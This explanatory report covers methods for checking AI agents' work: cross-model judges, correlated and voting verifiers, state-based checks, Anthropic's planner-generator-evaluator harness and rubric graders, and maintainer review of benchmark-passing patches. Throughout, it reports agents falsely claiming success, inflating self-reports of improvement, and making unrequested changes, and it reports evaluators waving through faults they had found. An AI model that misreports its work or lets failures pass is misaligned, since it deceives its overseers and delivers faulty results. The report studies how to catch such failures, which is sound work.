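A model with different training can help as an evaluator even if its ability is similar to the agent's. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to estimate whether the first had answered correctly. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they fed the first model's answer into the second and measured the probability the second model assigned to it. A very low probability was a warning of an error.

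On a large set of multiple-choice questions, this signal detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. A model's own uncertainty does not reveal the errors it makes with certainty.

The benefit on these questions did not depend on how much better the second model was at the task. When Qwen-7B checked answers from OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size, the AUROC rose from 0.503, no better than guessing, to 0.896. On some general-knowledge questions, however, a model's own uncertainty was at least as good a guide as the second model's.

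The method takes little compute because the second model reads the answer without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana suggest using it to select answers for a more demanding check. The method requires access to the second model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and they tested it only on small models answering short questions. The second model could also assign a low probability to a program that is unusual but correct.

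### Why repeated checks stop helping

Requiring work to pass a second evaluator as well can catch errors that the first misses, but it helps less when both miss the same errors.

Suppose a check misses 39% of errors, close to the average for the terminal agents. If a second check also misses 39%, independently of the first, both will miss 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%. Three independent checks would all miss about 6%, and five would all miss less than 1%.

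Now suppose that 25% of all errors are invisible to every check of this kind. They might all depend on a mistaken assumption that the model always makes. The check still misses 39% of errors overall, so it misses 14 percentage points of the 75% that are visible. Its miss rate on visible errors is 14/75, or about 18.7%. After k checks, the share of errors that remain is:

missed errors = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.187ᵏ

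Two checks miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.187², or about 28%. A third lowers this to 25.5%, and further checks can't lower it below 25%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops a general theory of checks applied in sequence. The first check removes most of the errors that are easy for it to find. The remaining errors are disproportionately ones that this kind of check misses, so each further check has harder errors to find and provides less evidence that the work is correct.

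Even when no error is invisible to every check, the benefit of adding checks falls quickly. In one of Han's examples, half of all answers are correct, and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average. Verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of answers that passed five checks would be correct. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%. After ten checks it rises to 98.2%, but the remaining error rate is about 3,000 times what it would be if the checks were independent.

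Repeated checks can also do harm by rejecting correct work. The table continues the example above, assuming that half of the agent's drafts are correct and that each check rejects 10% of correct drafts, independently of the other checks.

| Checks that a draft must pass | Errors missed if checks are independent | Errors missed if 25% are invisible | Correct drafts that pass | Pass reliability with invisible errors |
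|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 81% | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 73% | 74% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% | 59% | 70% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 25% | 35% | 58% |

Two checks give the most reliable passes here. After that, each extra check removes hardly any wrong drafts but still rejects one in ten of the correct ones. A pass after ten checks is less reliable than a pass after one. In practice, the same check might keep rejecting the same correct drafts, which would slow the decline. In Han's own example, where rejection rates vary, the share of passed answers that are correct peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

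These are calculations, and Han tested the methods for estimating the correlation only on simulated data. Real evaluators may share errors in ways too complicated for a single number to represent.

### Voting has the same problem

A system can follow the majority of evaluators instead of requiring every one to pass the work. This prevents one mistaken rejection from blocking a correct result. But if the evaluators make the same errors, the majority will make them too.

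*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five verifiers judging 512 items, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer. Each verifier gave the wrong verdict 35% of the time. When their errors were independent, following the majority raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then made the verifiers share more and more of their errors, and the gain fell from 0.11 to zero, because five verdicts with fully shared errors contain no more information than one.

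Voting can amplify errors. When each simulated verifier was wrong 65% of the time, following the majority lowered balanced accuracy from 0.36 to 0.24. A group of evaluators is therefore a poor choice for judging work that most of them usually misjudge.

Hu and colleagues also tested actual verifier models. Five calls with relatively independent errors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, while calls that shared a source of error reached 0.72 at almost the same cost. The overlap in errors was 0.78 for repeated calls to the same model, 0.54 for variants from one family and 0.32 for models from different families. This order fits the results of Lu and colleagues, but some caution is warranted because a standard measure of agreement in the same comparison rises as the overlap falls.

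Using evaluators from different model families does not guarantee independence. Han cites an experiment by Kohli (2026) in which the votes of nine leading models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Models from different companies may have picked up the same misconceptions from similar training text.

### Choosing the next check

A developer who asks the agent to review its work in the same conversation should start by moving the review to a new session. The same model can do the review, so this takes little setup. The new session should receive the original request, the acceptance criteria and the result, but not the agent's argument that the result is correct. Anthropic goes further with long coding jobs and gives them a separate evaluator.

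The next improvement is to use a model from another family. This takes more work, since the developer may have to adjust the instructions and send company data to a second provider. It makes most sense when the agent has already checked itself carefully or a false acceptance would have serious consequences. The experiments are less clear about which model to choose, so the developer should test candidates on errors the executing agent has made, because an evaluator that easily finds another model's mistakes may miss this agent's.

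The same collection of errors can show whether a repeated check is worth paying for. The developer runs the check twice on each wrong result and counts how often it misses the error both times. In the example with invisible errors, one check misses 39% and both miss 28%, instead of the 15% expected from independent checks. Han's formula turns this into a correlation:

correlation = (0.276 − 0.39²) / (0.39 × 0.61) ≈ 0.52

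A correlation this high is a good reason to spend the money on a different kind of check. Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation but not the share of errors the check will never find. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could hardly distinguish errors the check always missed from errors it missed 97% of the time, while fifty could.

Extra checks on one result also leave fewer calls for checking others. With a budget of 5,120 calls, Hu and colleagues could check 5,120 items once or 1,024 items five times. Five checks per item gave better verdicts but left four-fifths of the items unchecked. Their adaptive method chose the next verifier by how much new information it was likely to add and stopped when the answer was clear enough. It averaged 3.4 calls per item and had higher balanced accuracy than either fixed plan.

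In the billing repair, if a fresh session and a different model both consider it normal to count a month as 30 days, asking them again will probably not help. An evaluator that produces a bill for July, which has 31 days, could still catch the error.

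## Evaluators that inspect the system instead of the agent's report

An evaluator that uses a different model and a fresh context may still have access only to what the agent wrote. If the billing agent's record includes the sentence "I checked a July upgrade and the total is correct", an evaluator that reads only the record can assess whether the claim is plausible but can't confirm it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which agents reported that they had finished but the final state of the system showed otherwise. On τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers and update a company's database, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of these false claims, at 79%. Language-model judges that read the records often missed the failures because they took a confident closing message as a sign of success, although an agent that has failed without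 noticing writes the same kind of message. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent did not use.

### A loop that mistook stagnation for progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and varied what its evaluator could see. The agent had to edit a website to increase signups. In each of six rounds it proposed a change, which went live if the evaluator accepted it. Otherwise, the site returned to its previous version. A separate program simulated visitors and counted their signups, which depended on the page's size, its text length, the number of signup steps and whether the page clearly invited visitors to sign up. The agent could not access this program or its records.

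The researchers ran three evaluators three times each. The self-grading evaluator accepted any change the agent made and explained. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions could reduce signups. The externally grounded evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

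The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The counts below follow from the rates Park and Choi report. The signup figures are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Accepted, of 10 changes that did not help | Accepted, of 8 changes that helped | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
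| Agent's own report | 10 | 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 4 | 5 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0 | 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The verdicts in the bottom row are perfect by definition, because the researchers used the same signup count to accept changes and to score the verdicts. The stronger model read everything the agent produced but still accepted four changes that reduced signups and rejected three that increased them.

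In one self-graded run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a customer quote and other standard marketing features, and signups fell to 91, but its record listed six improvements.

The stronger model's mistakes were reasonable, because it could work out the size of a page from the files but not how visitors would react to it. It accepted a redesigned opening section with a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23, and rejected two rewrites that gained 15 and 16. In a control task, success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, such as an email field and exactly three signup steps, and the same model made no false acceptances. The self-grading evaluator still did badly, as half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

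The external count helped mainly by blocking bad changes. When the researchers told the agent only whether each change had passed, final signups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 average when the agent also saw the signup numbers.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the gap depends on how the researchers chose to make the simulated visitors respond. The simulation reused the same random draws for every version of the site, which removed chance differences between versions. A company watching real signups might need weeks to tell a gain of seven from chance. But the study began with a real web service, where an agent's loop had accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

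### Programs that read the result

Often the result is in a file or a database that a program can read directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for agents that operate 33 desktop applications, including browsers and spreadsheets. For each application, an agent wrote a program that reads the application's files, settings and other stored data. On 120 finished tasks, the programs agreed with people's verdicts on 113, while a language-model judge that read selected screenshots and the agent's record agreed on 95.

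Small errors that matter are hard to see in screenshots. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring ones, and the screenshot looks almost the same. A program that reads the file finds one cell filled and the other empty.

The programs had errors of their own, so state checks need testing like any other software. In 450 easy trial tasks, the programs disagreed with a language-model evaluator on 159, and in 76 of these the program was wrong. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76. Agreement with people on the 120 tasks rose from 85.2% before the repairs, only about six points above the judge, to 94.1% after them.

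### The intended change and nothing else

An agent can make the requested change and also damage something else. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, checks for this by comparing the database row by row before and after the task. A language model then judges whether the differences are the intended change and nothing more. The head of billing could ask for a similar check, in which the old and new code are both run on last month's customers and the bills compared. Only customers who switched versions should get a different bill.

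Often the evaluator has no access to the database, for example when the agent uses another company's website. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a design that checks the screen instead. The user sees a table of the values the agent should establish, the facts it must not change and what the applications currently show. One model operates the applications, then a separate verifier, which does not see that model's reasoning, examines new screenshots. The verifier passes the work only if the target fields show the right values, the protected fields have not changed and there is visible evidence that the agent made the change. Requiring this evidence prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing when the right value was already there.

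Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on an order and nothing else. When the agent enters the new postcode, the shop's website switches the order to a faster, more expensive delivery service. The agent reports that it has updated the address, which is true. The verifier opens the order again and finds that the delivery service has changed too.

| Field | Before | Required | On the screen afterwards | Verdict |
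|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | 8 Hill Road | 14 Mill Lane | 14 Mill Lane | Pass |
| Items | Two lamps | Unchanged | Two lamps | Pass |
| Delivery service | Standard, $5 | Unchanged | Express, $12 | Fail |
| Total | $85 | Unchanged | $92 | Fail |

The task fails, and the agent has to restore standard delivery or ask the customer. But the verifier checks only the fields on its list. If the agent also replaced the customer's default address for future orders, the verifier would miss the change unless that field was listed. A row-by-row comparison of the database would reveal it.

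Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks and scored the results with a separate program that could read the applications' internal data. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. All three used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. The other agents often stopped before a website had saved their changes, or altered neighboring fields. TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, compared with about four for the screenshot agent.

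A lead of three tasks in 36 could easily be chance. The scores also measure the agent and the verifier together, so they don't show how often the verifier passed faulty work. In a separate study, 37 people supervised replays of an agent's work through TaskVM and through a chat window. They rated their trust in TaskVM at 5.54 out of 7 and in the chat at 4.36. But by the end of the task, the share of successful corrections was the same with both.

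### How often judges accept failed web tasks

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptance directly in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They developed the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks, and compared it with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on runs that people had already marked as successes or failures.

The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria to mark separately. It writes the rubric from the task alone, because a model that has seen the agent's work tends to fit the criteria to it. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and studies the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. It also checks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a warranty to a purchase.

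The table gives results for 140 runs that Microsoft's own annotators labeled and 106 that outside annotators labeled.

| Judge and model | False acceptance, Microsoft's labels | False acceptance, outside labels | False rejection, Microsoft's labels | False rejection, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
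| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The 8% figure is probably the better guide to performance on new tasks, because the researchers refined the verifier against Microsoft's labels. Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter, but they still accepted about a quarter of the failures in the outside set. The Universal Verifier wrongly accepted far fewer failures with the same model, so its handling of the evidence seems to matter, but it also rejected nearly a third of successful runs.

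Some of those rejections may have been right. After the outside annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgments, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed failures they had missed, or the reasoning may have persuaded them wrongly.

When most runs fail, an evaluator that wrongly passes only 8% of failures can still pass many wrong results. The reported figures imply that about 17 of every 100 runs in the outside set succeeded. The Universal Verifier would pass about 12 of these and 7 of the 83 failures, so about 63% of its passes would be correct. The original WebVoyager judge would pass 15 successes and 50 failures, so 23% of its passes would be correct.

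Lenient judges also inflate published scores. On WebVoyager's tasks, the small web agent Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% according to WebVoyager's judge, but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Verifiers written for each task

Programs that check the final state are reliable when they are well made, but writing one for every task takes a lot of work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an agent write them. Their harness gives the agent the task and the system's starting state, but no correct solution and no attempts at the task, so the agent has to write a program that can pass or fail attempts it has never seen.

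Veritas adds three kinds of guidance. A header lists the evidence the verifier will receive and gives the system's state priority over anything the executing agent wrote. If none of the evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the verifier must leave it unchecked instead of inventing a test. A searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines supplies requirements the task may not mention. Under nine writing principles, the agent should judge outcomes, accept correct work in any form and fail work that only claims success.

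In one banking task, the executing agent had to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. The researchers took a successful run and removed the step that made the record. A verifier written with an ordinary harness passed the altered run because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas verifier checked the bank's database, found no record and rejected the run.

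Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of each test's official verifier, using attempts whose official verdicts they had checked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a verifier failed to give a verdict, the researchers counted the missing verdict as wrong. Every harness in the table used the model GLM-5.2.

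| Test | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, terminal tasks | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science 0.1, scientific computing | 0.548 | 0.474 |

These leads are modest. On τ²-bench, Veritas's lead was smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of one ordinary harness. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's harness outperformed Veritas on the three tests where the researchers could compare them. The writing principles seem to matter most on τ²-bench, where removing them lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.250. Without them, the agent added more checks and rejected more correct work.

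False rejection remained the main problem on Terminal-Bench. Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions supplied with the tasks. They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged results that the official tests also rejected. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a result was correct by at least 0.45/0.11, or about four, compared with 2.3 when terminal agents checked their own drafts. The comparison is rough because the researchers used simple methods to make the damaged results, and real mistakes may be harder to detect.

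The official verifiers more often made the opposite error and accepted results they should have rejected. On six Terminal-Bench tasks, they accepted damaged results that broke a requirement no test covered. In another collection, Agents' Last Exam, an official verifier compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

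The method partly explains the contrast on Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks on which the official verifier failed the reference solution, because they attributed those failures to their own test environment. This also removed any cases where the verifier was too strict. But their audit of Agents' Last Exam found a contrast in the same direction, with 91 suspected defects that made verifiers too lenient and 29 that made them too strict.

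### Where state checks stop

A state check works only if the evaluator can observe the result. Wang and colleagues point out that verifiers in public tests often have access that a working system lacks. The evaluator of the address change can read the shop's order page but may be unable to tell that the warehouse has already printed a label with the old address.

Some results are visible but hard to express as data. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because their programs could not check every requirement. In a diagram, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it appears to connect the right boxes. A model that looks at the picture has to make that judgment.

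Comparing states also reveals little when the correct action is to change nothing. In 24 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited, the agent was supposed to leave the database unchanged, perhaps because company policy forbade the customer's request. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of those 24. The evaluator would have had to read the conversation to see whether the agent had answered the customer.

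The check also needs a correct statement of what should be true. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent once removed the step in which new users confirmed their email addresses. Signups rose, so the change was an improvement by the external count. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and the owner of a real website may want it rejected too.

Comparing the old and new bills has the same weakness. It can show that only customers who switched versions received different bills, but someone still has to specify what each of those customers owes.

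## Anthropic's builder and evaluator for long coding runs

An evaluator that tests an application by using it still has to know what the application should do, and a user who requests a whole new program in one sentence leaves almost all of that unspecified. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, describes a system in which agents write the acceptance criteria themselves before they build anything. The article is probably the fullest public account of adding an evaluator to an agent that works for hours.

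Agents that reviewed their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. Applications from Anthropic's earlier systems often looked impressive but had faults that appeared only when someone used them. Rajasekaran first tried a separate evaluator on web-page designs, then on software. The evaluator was also a language model and tended to be generous to work by language models, but making it skeptical through instructions was much easier than making the executing agent critical of its own work.

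### Three agents and a written agreement

The system has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The specification describes what the product should do and leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in those would carry over into everything built on them. The generator, which is the executing agent, builds one feature at a time in stages that Rajasekaran calls sprints. It reviews its own work at the end of each sprint before handing it to the evaluator.

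Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing what "done" will mean. The generator writes a file that proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator replies in the same file or a new one. They continue until they agree, and the generator writes no code before then. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same system, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases.

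In the billing repair, this arrangement would have made the agent propose its test before writing the code. The evaluator could then have asked for a July bill as well, unless it made the same assumption about the length of months. No person approves the agreement. The agents check the specification as they negotiate, but the planner wrote it from the user's short request, so if the planner misread that request, the builder and evaluator could repeat the error.

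After each stage, the evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It clicks through the application as a user would and tests the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, taking into account the bugs it found. If any score falls below the minimum for that criterion, the stage fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

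The separate minimums prevent an attractive interface from making up for a button that does nothing. On a ten-point scale, for example, scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3 average 7.5, which might pass if only the average counted.

The evaluator has its own context and does not see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson report that the team tried sharing the generator's full record but preferred a structured handover, because the evaluator can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence from the record. That preference is consistent with the experiments in which models judged work more accurately in a fresh context.

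### The game-maker build

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once as a single agent and once in the three-agent system. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200.

The planner expanded the request into 16 features across ten stages. The agreement for the third stage, the level editor, contained 27 criteria.

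The single agent's program looked right at first. But when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to the controls. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, with no visible sign of where. The three-agent version produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, though it still had flaws, such as a character that overlapped the platform it landed on and a wall too high to jump over. Neither version made clear that users had to create characters before filling a level.

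The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on without investigating further. The evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and finished dragging the mouse. The Delete key did nothing because the code required two stored values and clicking an object set only one of them. A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the code with this last kind of fault had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

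The generator had already reviewed each stage before the evaluator saw it, so the faults the evaluator found were ones the generator had missed or not fixed. These faults are the best evidence in the report for using a separate evaluator.

The comparison between the two programs is weaker evidence. The three-agent system also had a planner and 18 times as long to work, so a single agent with the planner's specification and $200 to spend might have produced a playable game too. Rajasekaran also describes only one build of each kind and judged both personally, knowing which system had produced each. A fair test of the evaluator would use the planner and generator to build several applications with and without it, on the same budget, and have testers count the faults without knowing which system had built each application.

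The results also may not apply to existing software. Prabaker and Wilson present the game-maker build as an expensive experiment, and say the complete system mainly suits new projects unless developers customize and test it for an existing one. They name no internal Anthropic product that the system built from start to finish, although the company has used parts of the approach to develop Claude Code.

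### Correcting the evaluator

In early runs, the evaluator was a poor tester. Rajasekaran saw it find real faults, decide they were unimportant and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so subtler faults often got through. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that executing agents similarly explained away discrepancies in their own checks, and giving the check to another agent evidently doesn't remove this habit.

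Rajasekaran read the evaluator's records, disagreed with some of its verdicts and changed its instructions to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Even then, the finished program had small layout problems, some unintuitive controls and undiscovered bugs in features that took several menus or steps to reach.

A person was therefore checking the evaluator, and the $200 does not include that person's time. The evaluator improved in one engineer's view, but the report gives no error detection rate before or after the corrections, and no count of correct stages that the evaluator rejected. Readers can't tell how much faulty work it still passed.

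The evaluator's scores don't fill this gap. Prabaker and Wilson say scores help measure progress within one product or run but are not very comparable across different ones. They recommend reading the agents' complete records, because a summary can report a wrong action but omit what made it seem reasonable. A developer who read only the verdicts would not have known that the evaluator noticed a fault before approving the work.

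### What changed with a better model

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the system by removing most of it at once, but the smaller version did not reproduce the earlier results, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and examined the effect on the finished application. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this simplification work.

The division into stages was no longer necessary, because the new model could work coherently for more than two hours without it. The evaluator now checked the whole application after the build instead of after every stage. If it found faults, the generator worked on them and the evaluator checked again. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

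With Opus 4.5, the builds were close to the limit of what the generator could do well alone, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably, and for those the evaluator became unnecessary overhead, though it still helped with the parts that were difficult for the new model. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task goes beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

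The next build was a browser-based music-production program. It took just under four hours and cost $124.70. Rajasekaran breaks the cost down as follows.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
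| Third check | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

In the first check, the evaluator praised the design but found that users could see several central features without being able to use them. Users could not drag an audio clip along the timeline, and there were no panels for playing the instruments or graphical controls for the sound effects. The specification had explicitly asked for these features. In the second check, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything from the microphone, and that users still could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

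The three checks cost $10.39, or about 8% of the total, and the two further builds they prompted cost $42.77. Stopping after the first build would have cost $71.54, so the evaluator added $53.16, or 74%. Most of that money went to finishing features that the specification required but the generator had left incomplete. A budget for an evaluator therefore has to cover repairs as well as checks.

The evaluator could set a tempo, enter a melody and confirm that the program's controls responded, but it could not hear the music, so it had no way to tell whether it was any good. According to Prabaker and Wilson, when the people on the team listened, they found the program well developed and the music poor.

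### When a check pays for itself

Rajasekaran's rule considers how reliable the model is but not how much harm an error would do. A simple calculation can include both. Let p be the share of builds with a serious fault, d the share of those faults that the check detects, and s the amount saved by catching one before anyone uses the program, after paying for the repair. If the check costs c, it pays for itself when:

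p × d × s > c

The first check of the music program cost $3.24. If such a check detected 60% of serious faults and each one caught saved $100, it would pay for itself when more than 5.4% of builds had a serious fault. If a better model lowered that share to 2%, the check would save an average of $1.20, less than it costs to run.

Suppose instead that the program issues bills and a serious fault would cost the company $10,000. At the same 2%, the check saves $120 on average, far more than the $3.24 it costs. A better model would make such faults less common, but each one would still cost $10,000.

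The calculation leaves out false rejections, which matter more as the model improves because more of its builds are correct. The detection rate might also fall if a better model's remaining faults are harder to find, as the results from the terminal agents suggest.

### Conflicting advice for newer models

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues in general for removing parts that a newer model no longer needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle in a session, so Anthropic's developers periodically restarted the agent in a new session. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the restarts were no longer needed.

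Anthropic gives different advice for two later models on whether to remove separate verification. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete instructions to verify work, along with older harness steps that add separate verification. Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, and the guide says deleting these instructions saves computation without reducing quality. One of its sample instructions tells the model not to use subagents to double-check its own work.

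Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends regularly checking the work against the specification during long runs, using separate agents in fresh contexts, which it says "tend to outperform self-critique". It also suggests telling the model to compare every progress claim with a tool result from the session, which nearly eliminated invented status reports in Anthropic's tests.

The length of the work may explain part of the difference, since the Fable 5 guide concerns runs that can last for days. The Opus 5 guide doesn't rule out evaluators altogether, since it also says the model coordinates writers and verifiers effectively when managing a team of agents. But neither guide includes the measurements behind its advice on separate verification.

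In the experiment with terminal agents, the agents' unprompted checks missed almost four in ten wrong drafts, so the fact that a model already checks its own work may not be enough reason to remove an evaluator. To decide, a developer can run the same tasks with and without the evaluator and have someone independently count the wrong results that get through.

### A rubric and a grader as a service

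In May 2026, Anthropic began offering developers a similar loop, called "outcomes", in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The feature is still in beta, and Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains how it works. The developer writes a description of the result and a rubric for judging it. The service then creates a grader, an evaluator that examines the result in a fresh context. If the result fails any criterion, the grader's explanation goes back to the executing agent, which revises the work.

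Here a person supplies the criteria, whereas in Rajasekaran's system the agents negotiate them. The grader can use the same tools as the executing agent, so it can open files and web pages, while the evaluator behind Claude Code's "/goal" command can only read the conversation.

By default, the loop allows three attempts, and developers can raise the limit to 20. Each evaluation ends in one of five verdicts.

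| Verdict | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The result meets the rubric | The agent stops |
| Needs revision | The result does not yet meet the rubric | The agent tries again |
| Maximum iterations reached | The attempts have run out | The agent writes a closing message and stops, with no further check |
| Failed | The rubric does not fit the task, for example because it contradicts the description | The agent stops |
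| Interrupted | The developer has interrupted the session | Work on the outcome pauses |

The agent stops when its work passes or its attempts run out. A program that collects the files as soon as the agent stops could therefore deliver work that the grader rejected, unless it reads the verdict first. Claude Code has a similar limit. According to Anthropic's *best practices* for that product, a developer can use a script to block the agent from stopping until a check passes, but Claude Code lets it stop anyway after eight consecutive blocks.

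Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), reports that agents using outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It also reports improvements of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint slides. The larger gains on hard problems fit Rajasekaran's observation that an evaluator helps most near the limit of the model's ability.

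These figures come from internal tests by the company that sells the service. The announcement does not state how the company ran the tests, how many tasks they included, or who or what judged success. It also does not state whether the agent in the comparison had the rubric or as many attempts. If that agent had neither, some of the gain could come from clearer instructions and extra attempts rather than from the grader's independence. The size of the gain on documents is also uncertain. Starting from a success rate of 50%, an improvement of 8.4% would mean 54.2% if it is relative or 58.4% if it is in percentage points.

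### How much depends on the rubric

A separate grader can still approve everything. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) call this the default failure in *Outcomes*, Anthropic's practical guide to the feature. If the rubric only requires a report to cover a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on the topic and pass the report without opening a source. They recommend criteria that force the grader to produce evidence, such as a particular figure or a page it has opened. They also advise listing what the grader should ignore, because it may otherwise demand style changes or extra work that nobody requested.

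In their example, an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The rubric required the brief to give a charging company's profit or loss, taken from the company's latest annual or quarterly report to the US financial regulator and not from a press release.

The grader rejected the first draft, which cited a news article. It also rejected the second, which cited an official-looking document on the regulator's website that was actually a press release filed by the company. The third draft cited the annual report and passed about 13 minutes after the start. The agent's instructions were only to provide the economics of a named company, so the news article might have satisfied them.

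The final pass nevertheless seems too lenient. The rubric required every quotation to support the claim it accompanied, but the quotation for the company's loss was only the heading of a financial table, without the figure. The figure also came from the 2024 annual report, although the run was in spring 2026, when the company should already have filed newer reports. The grader reported that the brief fully met all seven coverage requirements and that every quotation supported its claim. A person comparing the brief's list of sources with the rubric could have found both problems in a few minutes.

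## People who accept or reject finished work

People can catch faults that no rubric mentions, because they know things about good work that nobody has written down. But agents can now produce work faster than people can read it.

### Patches that passed the tests

In open-source software projects, maintainers decide which changes become part of the program. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, or PR, and a maintainer either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reports what maintainers decided about patches written by agents.

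METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 different problems, written by agents built on five models. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written a patch, though the style of the code may have revealed this for some patches. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being ready.

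The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the official tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of these patches did not fix the reported problem, contained bugs or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Better tests might have caught the bugs and breakages, but it is much harder to write a test that detects working code the next programmer will struggle to change.

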